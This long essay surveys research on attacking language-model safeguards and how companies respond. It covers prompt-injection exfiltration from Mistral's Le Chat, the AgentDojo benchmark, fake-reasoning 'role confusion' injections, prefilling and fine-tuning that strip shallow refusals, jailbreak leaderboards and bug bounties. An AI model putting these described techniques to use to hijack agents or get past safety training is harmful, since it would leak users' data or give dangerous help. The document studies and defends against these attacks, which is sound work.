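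The group reported the attack to Mistral on September 9, 2024. Four days later, Mistral stopped Le Chat from displaying external images, and the group confirmed that this blocked the leak. In its *Changelog*, Mistral credits Xiaohan Fu and Earlence Fernandes, describes the attack and says it affected no users. A company statement that names both the finding and the fix is the strongest evidence on the scale. The evidence is also better than in the Gemini case in one respect, because the researchers tested the fix themselves. The makers of ChatGLM were much slower. The group notified them on September 18 and had to try several times through different channels before they began working on the problem.

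The most original part of *Imprompter* was the unreadable text, but Mistral fixed the image leak, which a researcher had already described in ChatGPT in 2023. Mistral could have closed it before anyone reported it. Other companies had left it open too. Anthropic fixed a similar leak in Claude's iPhone app in December 2024, according to a researcher quoted by Willison (2024).

Blocking images also left other ways to get data out. *Mistral LeChat Data Exfiltration via Email Embedded Indirect Prompt Injection*, an undated notice from the AI bug bounty program 0DIN, describes an email whose instructions made Le Chat send conversation data to an attacker's web address. 0DIN does not publish enough detail to show whether the attack came before or after Mistral's fix.

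### Why injection reports get a better reception

Google thanked the researchers publicly and Mistral credited them by name, while university jailbreak papers have often received only an acknowledgment or no public response. The main reason is probably that the victim of an injection did nothing wrong. If Gemini opens someone's windows because of a stranger's invitation, Google can hardly argue that the user asked for it. In a jailbreak, the user requested the output, and the company can reply that it was harmless or easy to find elsewhere.

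Such disagreements can extend to export controls, as they did in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. According to Willison, Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the jailbreak report behind the controls and told The Atlantic that it showed "the model working as intended" for defense.

Prompt injection also fits procedures that companies already have. Security teams have spent decades handling reports that an outsider can read or change a user's data, and many bug bounties cover those harms more readily than models giving forbidden answers. The flaw is in a specific product, and engineers can often change part of it without retraining the model. For example, Google added confirmations and Mistral turned off a display feature. A jailbreak usually has no equivalent remedy, although a company can add it to a classifier's training data.

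The contrast is less sharp than it appears. Researchers and companies are more likely to publicize a report that ended well, and ChatGLM's makers left a report of a working attack with an obvious victim unanswered for weeks. A company may also respond more graciously when the fix requires little sacrifice. Mistral lost only a minor feature by disabling external images, whereas requiring confirmation for every action would defeat much of an assistant's purpose.

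### Measuring how often agents fall for it

Companies need more than a few filmed demonstrations to know whether their repairs work. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues built a public test for this, *AgentDojo* (2024), at ETH Zurich with Invariant Labs, a company where several of them also worked. The test gives an agent a simulated mailbox, bank account, travel service or Slack workspace, along with ordinary tasks such as counting the day's appointments. The attacker's text appears in places an outsider could realistically control, such as an incoming email.

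Each ordinary task meets each attacker goal in the same environment:

| Environment | Ordinary tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark measures usefulness as the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack under way, and security as the attack success rate across the 629 test cases. Both measures are necessary because an agent that refuses to open any email would be secure but useless. A short program checks the simulated accounts afterward for changes such as money having moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the injected text might hijack it too.

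In the 2024 tests, every model failed more than a third of the tasks even without an attack. Better models were often easier to hijack, probably because weaker ones made mistakes while trying to carry out the attacker's instructions. Against GPT-4o, the best single prompt succeeded in 47.7% of cases, and choosing the most effective of four prompts for each task raised the rate further. Addressing the model as "Claude" instead of by its own name roughly halved the success rate of one version of the prompt.

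The best defense made GPT-4o choose its tools before it read any outside content. If the user only wanted a summary of their mail, the agent could not send any, so an injected request to forward a password had no effect. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. However, in 17% of the test cases the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attacker's, so the defense offered no protection. An agent that pays a bill, for example, must be able to transfer money. The defense also struggles when the agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they come from attacks not adapted to the defenses.

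Governments adopted the benchmark quickly. The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, made its own version, according to NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*. It extended the benchmark for a joint red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute, as UK AISI's *AgentDojo* notes, and the UK institute includes the benchmark in its public library of tests. In the American work, repeating each attack raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to a summary by the software company Weights & Biases. More recently, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models remained more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones.

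This is the third kind of evidence on the scale, adoption of a university method, except that governments adopted it. The adoption is easy to verify because the code is public. It does not show that any company changed a safeguard, although a developer whose model does badly in a government test has an obvious reason to change one.

Academics still use AgentDojo too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a larger version with more than 900 test cases. *StepGuard* (2026) uses it alongside AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and less predictable plans. AgentDyn also includes outside instructions that the agent should follow, such as the steps in a software guide, so an agent cannot do well by ignoring every instruction it reads.

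The attacks in an old benchmark are public, so it is a poor guide to how a newer model would handle unfamiliar attacks. Competitions are more informative. In a Gray Swan competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models over three weeks. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and people kept finding new attacks at a steady pace until the end. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

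### Role confusion

Agents still follow injected instructions even though the input labels those instructions as tool output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models infer who wrote a text mostly from how it sounds. Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui did the work as independent researchers, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell is at MIT.

Reasoning models use separate labels for the user's words, tool output and their own reasoning, and they give the most weight to their own reasoning when deciding what to do next. Researchers wrote fake reasoning that concluded that a harmful request was allowed, and put it in the user's message. On 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied at most 4% of the time with the plain requests or standard jailbreaks. With the fake reasoning, the three GPT-5 models complied 17% to 52% of the time and the other three more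 than 80%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones, so compliance doesn't seem to have depended on the logic.

The team then had another model reword the fake reasoning, keeping the argument but removing phrasing typical of the target's own reasoning. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that style matters more than content, but the tests used jailbreaks typed by the user, so they do not measure how well a reworded web page would hijack an agent.

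The team gave agents access to a file of secrets and asked them to summarize a web page. An ordinary injection got agents to upload the file at most 2% of the time, except on the smallest model, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding fake reasoning to the page raised the success rates to between 56% and 70%.

The team used white-box access to examine the internal states of four open-weight models. It placed identical passages of web text under each label and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal state. Since the words were the same every time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. The team then gave the models text that sounded like a user but carried the tool label. The classifier still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text was the user's, so sounding like a user affected the models' internal states nearly as much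 as carrying the user label did.

This measure also predicted which injections would work. The team put one command into 212 different framings and made 1,000 attempts on an agent. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time where it registered most. The classifier made its prediction before the model wrote anything. The result is a correlation, since a framing could affect the classifier and the model's behavior separately, but it held when the team accounted for the role each framing claimed.

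The largest model the team could inspect had about 120 billion parameters, and the strongest closed models may separate roles better. If they don't, training them on known attacks mostly teaches them to recognize familiar wording, which would explain how a model can do well on a benchmark and still fail against a new attack. In that case, Google's confirmations and Mistral's image block look like better defenses, because they limit the damage even when an attack succeeds. Ye and colleagues report no response from OpenAI, so their study cannot yet be placed on the scale.

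## Explaining and measuring why safeguards fail

University groups also try to explain why so many different attacks work, and to measure attacks well enough to compare them. The influence of a theory or benchmark is harder to trace than that of a bug report, which can lead directly to a patch.

### Refusals only a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. Five of the eight authors were at Princeton and three at Google DeepMind. Xiangyu Qi, the lead author, had led the 2023 study that removed GPT-3.5's refusals by fine-tuning it. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in April 2025.

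Refusals tend to start the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Researchers also tested the base version of this model, which has had no safety training, on 330 harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but the rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Text that begins by declining rarely goes on to comply, and the base model had already learned this pattern. Safety training could therefore look successful even if it changed little more than the opening words of the model's answers.

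To check whether real safety training works this way, the team compared the safety-trained model with the base model one token at a time. It gave both models a harmful request x and the first k − 1 tokens of a harmful answer y, then compared their probabilities for the next token. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums over every candidate token v:

D(k) = Σ_v p_safe(v | x, y_<k) × log [ p_safe(v | x, y_<k) / p_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

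Suppose the first token could only be "Sure" or "Sorry". The base model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the safety-trained model gives them 1% and 99%. The divergence between the models is then about 2.2. It would be zero if their probabilities were the same. In Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was high for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much lower after that.

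An attacker who gets past the opening should therefore face a model that behaves much like the untrained one. The team tested this by prefilling, or writing the start of the model's answer for it. Llama 2 produced harmful content for 42.1% of the requests when given five tokens of a harmful answer, and for 57.0% when given 40. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its answers, and in 2024 Anthropic's API also let customers prefill Claude's.

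The theory links several seemingly unrelated attacks. The suffixes that Zou and colleagues computed in 2023 make the model more likely to begin its answer by complying. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the first few tokens most, which may be why it works so quickly. Six training steps raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Sampling many answers at unusual settings also works, presumably because one of them starts without a refusal.

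Training probably has this effect because it contains few examples of answers that begin with harmful content and then turn into a refusal. When people write example answers to a request for bomb instructions, they refuse from the start. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is almost never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening.

### Two remedies and their uptake

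One remedy is to supply the missing examples. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples that paired a harmful request with a refusal. Half the time, they inserted 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model learned to stop partway through. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness.

| Attack on Llama 2 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
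| Prefilling 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computed suffix (GCG) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

In a test of general usefulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The experiment is good evidence for the theory because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the attacks weakened. But GCG still worked about half as often as before, so shallow alignment does not fully explain why GCG works. The reported prefilling tests also stopped at 40 tokens, well within the range that the training covered.

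The other remedy protects the opening tokens when a customer fine-tunes the model. It multiplies the training signal for each token by

weight = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_original)^β)

where p_original and p_new are the token's probabilities before and during fine-tuning. The weight starts at 1. If fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from 0.1% to 10%, the weight is 0.77 when β is 0.1, but only 0.0002 when β is 2. The team used β = 2 for the second to fifth tokens, 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the rest, so the opening could barely change while later text could. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. Customers could still train it for their own tasks, although accuracy on math problems reached only 37.4% instead of 41.7%. This only works if the company controls the fine-tuning, since anyone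 who downloads the weights can simply leave out the restriction.

Other researchers have developed the idea further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured suppression of harmful text at each position in an answer, and reported that its training method suppressed such text about three times as strongly as a standard method, including deep into the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The model's internal state at the inserted marker shows much more clearly whether the text is harmful.

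There is little sign that companies adopted either of the original remedies. In *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Princeton's account of the research, O'Regan (2025) reports that OpenAI partly funded the work and now employs Qi in AI safety. She names no company that uses the method. Peter Henderson, one of the Princeton professors involved, told her that deeper constraints could make a model less useful. A company that hires a researcher probably values the work, but hiring does not count as evidence of influence.

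At least one recent model still has the weakness. FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but with up to 99.4% when the testers supplied the same short opening every time (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026).

### Two graders and one set of answers

All these percentages depend on who or what decides whether an answer is harmful. Early jailbreak studies often searched answers for particular phrases, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position*. A phrase search counts every answer that doesn't begin with an apology or a refusal as harmful, while a grader that checks for usefulness counts only answers that are specific, address the original request and would help.

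| What the model wrote | Number | Phrase grader | Usefulness grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain refusal | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Sure", followed by safety advice | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Generalities about the topic | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Detailed help with a different task | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An apology, followed by detailed help | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Detailed help | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack success rate | 10 | 70% | 20% |

The phrase grader overstates the rate by a factor of 3.5 and misses one of the two useful answers, so a paper that relied on it could report 70% without fabricating any data.

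In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) at Berkeley built a set of requests for specific harmful information and a grader that scored how useful the answers were. They found that earlier methods significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human judgments. One reason was that the jailbreaks that got past safety training also tended to make the model less capable. This fits what Yong and colleagues saw when GPT-4 answered harmful requests in Hmong and Guarani without giving much usable help.

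Papers were also hard to compare because researchers chose their own requests, models and graders. *HarmBench* (2024) ran 18 attack methods against 33 models under the same rules. Its grader, trained to imitate human judgments, agreed with people about as often as GPT-4 did, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). *JailbreakBench* (2024), whose contributors included people from the PAIR and AgentDojo teams, stores the jailbreak prompts themselves, so researchers can test new defenses against the same attacks as old ones and check each other's claimed successes without rebuilding the attacks.

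OpenAI adopted StrongREJECT as one of its jailbreak tests and reported the results in the December 2024 system card for its o1 model. A company's adoption of a university benchmark is the third-strongest kind of evidence on the scale.

Phrase graders have become even less reliable since then, because OpenAI now trains models to help with the safe part of a harmful request. A question about making explosives might get a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture, as Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, explained in an interview (The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*). Such an answer doesn't help the user make explosives, even though it contains no refusal.

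The finding that jailbreaks make models less capable may be going out of date. Gleave cites work from ETH Zurich in which a jailbreak cut a model's accuracy by as much as 92%, but also newer work from Anthropic in which the loss nearly vanished on frontier models. The ETH result came from models trained to refuse math problems, whose answers are easy to check. Jailbroken answers from 2023 models were often poor, but it would be risky to assume the same of current models.

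Benchmarks can also reward a model for refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a new index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The consortium MLCommons acknowledges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) that it can be hard to tell whether a score reflects the model's robustness or how testers ran the evaluation.

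### Defenses against an attacker who adapts

A good grader doesn't help much if the attacks are too easy. Suppose a new filter blocks 98 of 100 published jailbreaks. Its designers could report a 2% attack success rate, but a real attacker would keep rewording a prompt until it passed, then reuse the wording that worked. A test on a fixed set of jailbreaks is static, while an adaptive test lets the attacker study the defense and respond to it.

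*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defense using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

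Anish Athalye and his colleagues had already broken most of a group of image defenses in much the same way in 2018, so the field had plenty of warning. The later result also makes some of the encouraging numbers in university papers less convincing, such as those for the defenses in AgentDojo.

Adaptive tests can overstate how vulnerable a commercial product is. They often allow the attacker a very large number of attempts, while a company can ban an account after a few dozen. Most of the 12 defenses were also single methods, but companies use several layers. A defense that fails against an adaptive attack may still be useful as one layer, but its designers shouldn't claim that it nearly solves the problem.

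### The case against more jailbreak papers

Some of the strongest criticism of university jailbreak research comes from people who do it. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Javier Rando of ETH Zurich compared the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which researchers competed for small gains in accuracy. He argued that too many papers slightly change a known method and report a 5% improvement on models already known to be vulnerable. He pointed out that researchers still test defenses with the original GCG rather than its slightly better successors.

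Rando contrasted this with research on buffer overflows, a software flaw in which a program writes past the memory reserved for an input, sometimes letting an attacker run their own code. After the classic paper on the subject, researchers didn't publish hundreds more overflows. The important papers introduced new ways to exploit the flaw or defend against it.

He wanted jailbreak papers at major conferences to either break a system that someone claims is robust or study a new kind of product. He saw little value in papers that offer another fictional scenario, another encoding or a small rewording that gets around a patch.

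The ICLR Blogposts version of the essay includes several replies. One said that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance. Rando accepted this and suggested asking outside colleagues early. Another said that minor papers train people and build knowledge that could lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed, but thought researchers should choose more promising problems when they can, because their work might matter more there. Others said that models were becoming more robust. Rando attributed most of the improvement to closed systems with many components, which protect users but make it harder for outsiders to understand the underlying problem.

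The record so far mostly supports him. Companies made changes after researchers reported attacks that were new or newly shown to work on a real product, including computed suffixes, a leaked model layer, memorized training data and hijacked assistants. No company is known to have changed a safeguard because someone raised an existing jailbreak's success rate by a few percentage points. However, small variations can matter. Dropbox reported an attack using repeated pairs of tokens, a minor variant of one that had been patched, and OpenAI blocked it within five days.

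Retesting old attacks can also show that a company has done nothing about them. FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to *Security Stress Test* (2026). The result wouldn't meet Rando's standard for a conference paper, but it would be useful to anyone choosing a model.

Rando and colleagues argue in a position paper that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. In a typical image study, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. A jailbreak study has no such limit on the input and no agreed definition of harm. If any harmful output counts as success, asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence is a successful attack. Automated search is also less effective on text, so the strongest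 attacks often come from people, and it is hard to know whether a better attack exists.

The criticisms of evaluation in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (the version published in 2026) apply even to newer graders that use a language model as a judge. The judge can be fooled, and a defense can score well just because its filter resembles the judge and makes the same mistakes.

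Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the problems are harder because researchers have moved from toy puzzles to real products, and the view that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. They reply that newer models may be harder to attack on average while the worst case has hardly improved. They would like researchers to state in each paper whether they are demonstrating a real danger or studying a narrow problem with clear rules.

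Gleave spent a decade working on adversarial robustness, mostly convinced that the problem was unsolvable, but he now thinks defenders have the advantage in stopping models from giving detailed harmful help over many turns. An attacker has to keep the model cooperative for thousands of tokens without triggering a monitor, which is much harder than getting an image classifier to mislabel a picture. Both views could be right, since a company can make its product safer without outsiders learning which part of it worked.

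### How far known attacks get

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested whether widely available jailbreaks still work on four companies' flagship models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, most adapted from academic papers, code repositories and online forums, plus a few of their own. The collection includes 23 core ways to present a harmful request, 21 additions such as a false claim of authority, 17 ways to disguise text and six follow-up messages. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

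The 360 harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 in each category. Half were technical questions whose content was dangerous even without a stated motive, and half made the harmful intent obvious. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per category. Combinations that worked on at least half moved on to 24 requests, and those that passed that round were tested on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a category.

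| Model | Found in 1,000 random combinations | Found in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two costs, from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are statistical lower bounds. Finding no successes in 1,000 random attempts is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, so a longer search might have found one. All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

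The gap between $58 and $14,000 is at least 240-fold, too large for grading errors to explain. The automated grader counted an answer as a jailbreak only if it complied, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful points on a checklist for that request. In a check of 600 answers, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

Those misses could affect the results for individual categories. In biology, the grader missed 33% of the real jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly across requests, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score 67%, below the 75% threshold. They can't have been spread that evenly, because the team found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But some of Grok's and Gemini's apparent strength in biology may come from the grader's misses. Gleave attributes that strength to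 companies having started with biology, where the line between dangerous and ordinary questions is clearer than in chemistry.

The team also fixed every prompt in advance, which excluded the most powerful attacks, such as PAIR and GCG, that search for a prompt that works on a particular target. The leaderboard therefore shows that Fable 5 and Sol withstood a large sample of familiar techniques, but it provides little evidence about how they would do against an attacker who adapts. The team also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

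The UK AI Security Institute's results help fill that gap. The institute tested the two models that Davies described, one broken in ten minutes and the other in more than seven hours, with requests about biological misuse. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the testers had to invent a new universal jailbreak for the later model. The institute calls the difference in time a roughly 40-fold increase in expert effort and expects a novice to need far longer. Its jailbreaks generally produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

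In May 2026, the same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Gleave estimates that breaking OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models now takes a determined expert weeks. These figures cover different subjects and standards of success, so they don't form a trend, but in both cases skilled people can still get past the safeguards.

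University attacks probably still succeed against the best-defended models only when a group does something new. Published techniques are enough for weaker targets, but Anthropic and OpenAI can read the same papers and prepare defenses. Gleave says that attacks computed on open models, the easy route that Zou and colleagues used, transfer less well as companies' training methods have diverged. He considers the modern successor to be adaptive search on the closed model itself, such as the UK institute's method, which learns only from whether each attempt was flagged. A university group could in principle do the same if the company didn't ban its account first.

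### What specialist testers have

Practice is probably the specialists' biggest advantage. In a little over two years, the UK institute studied more than 30 frontier systems, and a red team that does this work every day develops techniques that aren't in any paper. Experience can matter a great deal, since about 77% of the combinations the FAR.AI red-teamer chose produced a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. The red-teamer mostly knew which existing techniques worked well together, and hadn't discovered a secret weakness. A doctoral student can learn these skills, but may graduate soon after getting good at them.

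Specialists also have much more data. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. The company keeps its test questions private so they don't end up in models' training data. A university that makes its benchmark public lets other people check the results but also lets companies train on the questions.

A university computer-security group may also lack the subject knowledge to tell a useful answer from a wrong one that sounds confident. FAR.AI used two outside firms to review its technical questions, with two experts rating each one. Universities employ many chemists and biologists, but the group would have to recruit them and find a safe way to handle dangerous answers.

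The first round of FAR.AI's test alone took 60,000 prompts per model (1,500 combinations × 40 requests). At the earlier estimate of 6.8 cents per attempt for a flagship model, that would cost about $4,080, four times the usual research grant from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Finally, specialists have people at the companies who will act on what they find. The UK AI Security Institute says its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, and led to fixes. But even specialists don't always get this response. Gleave says one developer told FAR.AI that fixing a serious universal jailbreak was not on its roadmap, while another treated the same kind of finding as a top priority.

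University groups can compensate for some of this by working on questions that specialists have less time for, such as why refusals fail or whether a grader works well. The leaderboard depends on that work, since it takes many of its techniques from published papers and uses the kind of strict grading that StrongREJECT argued for. But less of what the specialists learn now reaches universities. FAR.AI removed details of the successful jailbreaks from its public report and offers the full version on request to governments, AI developers and established security researchers, so a student starting a first project would have trouble getting it.

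## Bug bounties for AI safety

A student who knows nobody at an AI company can still report a flaw through its bug bounty, and sometimes get paid. Software companies have run these programs for years. In 2024, Meta received nearly 10,000 reports and paid more than $2.3 million for nearly 600 valid ones, or roughly $4,000 each on average, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic now offer much larger rewards for certain jailbreaks, but they choose who may take part and require participants to keep their findings secret.

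### From application to payment

In a typical software bounty, anyone can test the listed products, and the company pays the first person to report each bug. An engineer repeats the steps in the report, sees the bug and fixes it. A bounty for universal jailbreaks usually goes more like this:

1. The researcher applies. For its 2025 programs, OpenAI asked for a name, an affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan.
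2. If the company accepts, the researcher signs an NDA and gets access. Anthropic provides free use of a model with the same classifiers as its most advanced public one, for authorized red teaming only.
3. The company supplies a fixed set of harmful questions, and the researcher looks for one jailbreak that gets detailed answers to all of them.
4. The company grades the answers. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes an internal rubric for detail and accuracy and a sliding scale of rewards up to $35,000, at the company's sole discretion.
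5. The researcher may tell people about having taken part. Revealing the jailbreak requires Anthropic's permission, even after the company has fixed it.

The fixed questions make it much easier to decide who has won, since people could disagree about whether a single bad answer matters. They also narrow the search for jailbreaks. Anthropic's current questions are all about biological threats, so a jailbreak that works only on other subjects earns no reward in its program.

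Permission to send thousands of harmful requests without risking a ban may be worth as much to a student as the reward.

### OpenAI starts paying for jailbreaks

OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in April 2023, with rewards of $200 to $20,000 for security flaws and nothing for jailbreaks, according to The Verge's *OpenAI offers bug bounty for ChatGPT*. OpenAI explained in its rules that safety problems in a model "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and sent people who found them to a feedback form. However, it said it might reward academic research on model safety "in some very limited cases". Researchers could email their papers for consideration, but OpenAI did not say which would qualify.

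Two years later, OpenAI began paying for universal jailbreaks in biology:

| Announced | Model | Test | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | 5 questions on biology | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, plus GPT-5.5 until July 27 | A set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

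OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered its top prize to the first person to get every question answered using a single prompt from a fresh chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get them all answered using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added the requirement that the jailbreak not trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) dropped the $10,000 prize, though OpenAI could still make smaller awards for partial success.

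In July 2026, OpenAI made the program permanent and doubled the reward. It did not explain the increase or say whether anyone had won an earlier round. A company might pay more because jailbreaks have become harder to find, too few skilled people applied, or a competitor offers $35,000. As of late October, OpenAI's public page still listed GPT-5.6 and a $50,000 reward, even though GPT-6 Astra had come out in September. OpenAI tells accepted researchers about changes in scope, so they may know of changes that are not public.

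OpenAI also runs a public Safety Bug Bounty, which it announced in March 2026. This covers three kinds of flaw:

- An agent does something harmful, for example because a stranger's text has hijacked it.
- A model reveals OpenAI's proprietary information, such as details of its hidden reasoning.
- Someone gets around the company's account controls, for instance by evading a ban.

OpenAI's bug bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may still pay, case by case, for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear remedy. The jailbreak suffixes that Zou and colleagues computed in 2023 would therefore probably not have earned a bounty, while a prompt injection attack like the one in *Imprompter* could qualify.

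To qualify for OpenAI's bounty, a hijacking attack must work at least 50% of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this far too demanding. An injection that works one time in ten does not qualify, though an attacker could email it to thousands of people. The rule does save OpenAI's staff from repeating an attack dozens of times to confirm it. If OpenAI lowered the threshold but required researchers to submit, say, 100 logged attempts, the program would catch more dangerous flaws without leaving all the work to the company.

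According to the essay, the program had rewarded only six reports, and its average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. (The essay dates the program to July 2025, so it may have started privately before the announcement.) The author thinks this is most likely because OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but notes that few people may know about the program, or that OpenAI may be grading strictly to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish its decisions, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

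OpenAI still pays much more for conventional security flaws than for safety flaws. The Safety Bug Bounty's maximum was $7,500 at launch, compared with $100,000 for security, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the security maximum to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

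### Anthropic's public test

Anthropic first offered a reward specifically for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, when it invited experienced researchers to attack safeguards it had not yet released, for up to $15,000 (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*).

The safeguards were an early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic lists the kinds of content that are allowed and forbidden (for example, recipes for mustard are allowed but not for mustard gas). Claude then generates many examples of each, and Anthropic uses them to train classifiers that screen both requests and answers.

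Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. Nobody succeeded, but the version they tested refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic could not easily have offered it to customers.

An updated version was more practical, increasing the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% when Claude had no classifiers.

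From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a Claude model guarded by the classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. The number who passed the first level was also 339, so the participant count may leave out people who did not pass it.

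Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. The team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova had the only jailbreak that Anthropic considered universal. Hunter Senft-Grupp's was borderline, because it needed parts of the answer to the last question and substantial changes for some other questions. Valen Tagliabue, who finished first, and Andres Aldana each used several jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* from HackerOne, which runs Anthropic's bounties.

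Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day of the test. It then added awards for the other two entrants, bringing the total to $55,000. That averages about $15 an hour over all 3,700 hours, but almost everyone received nothing.

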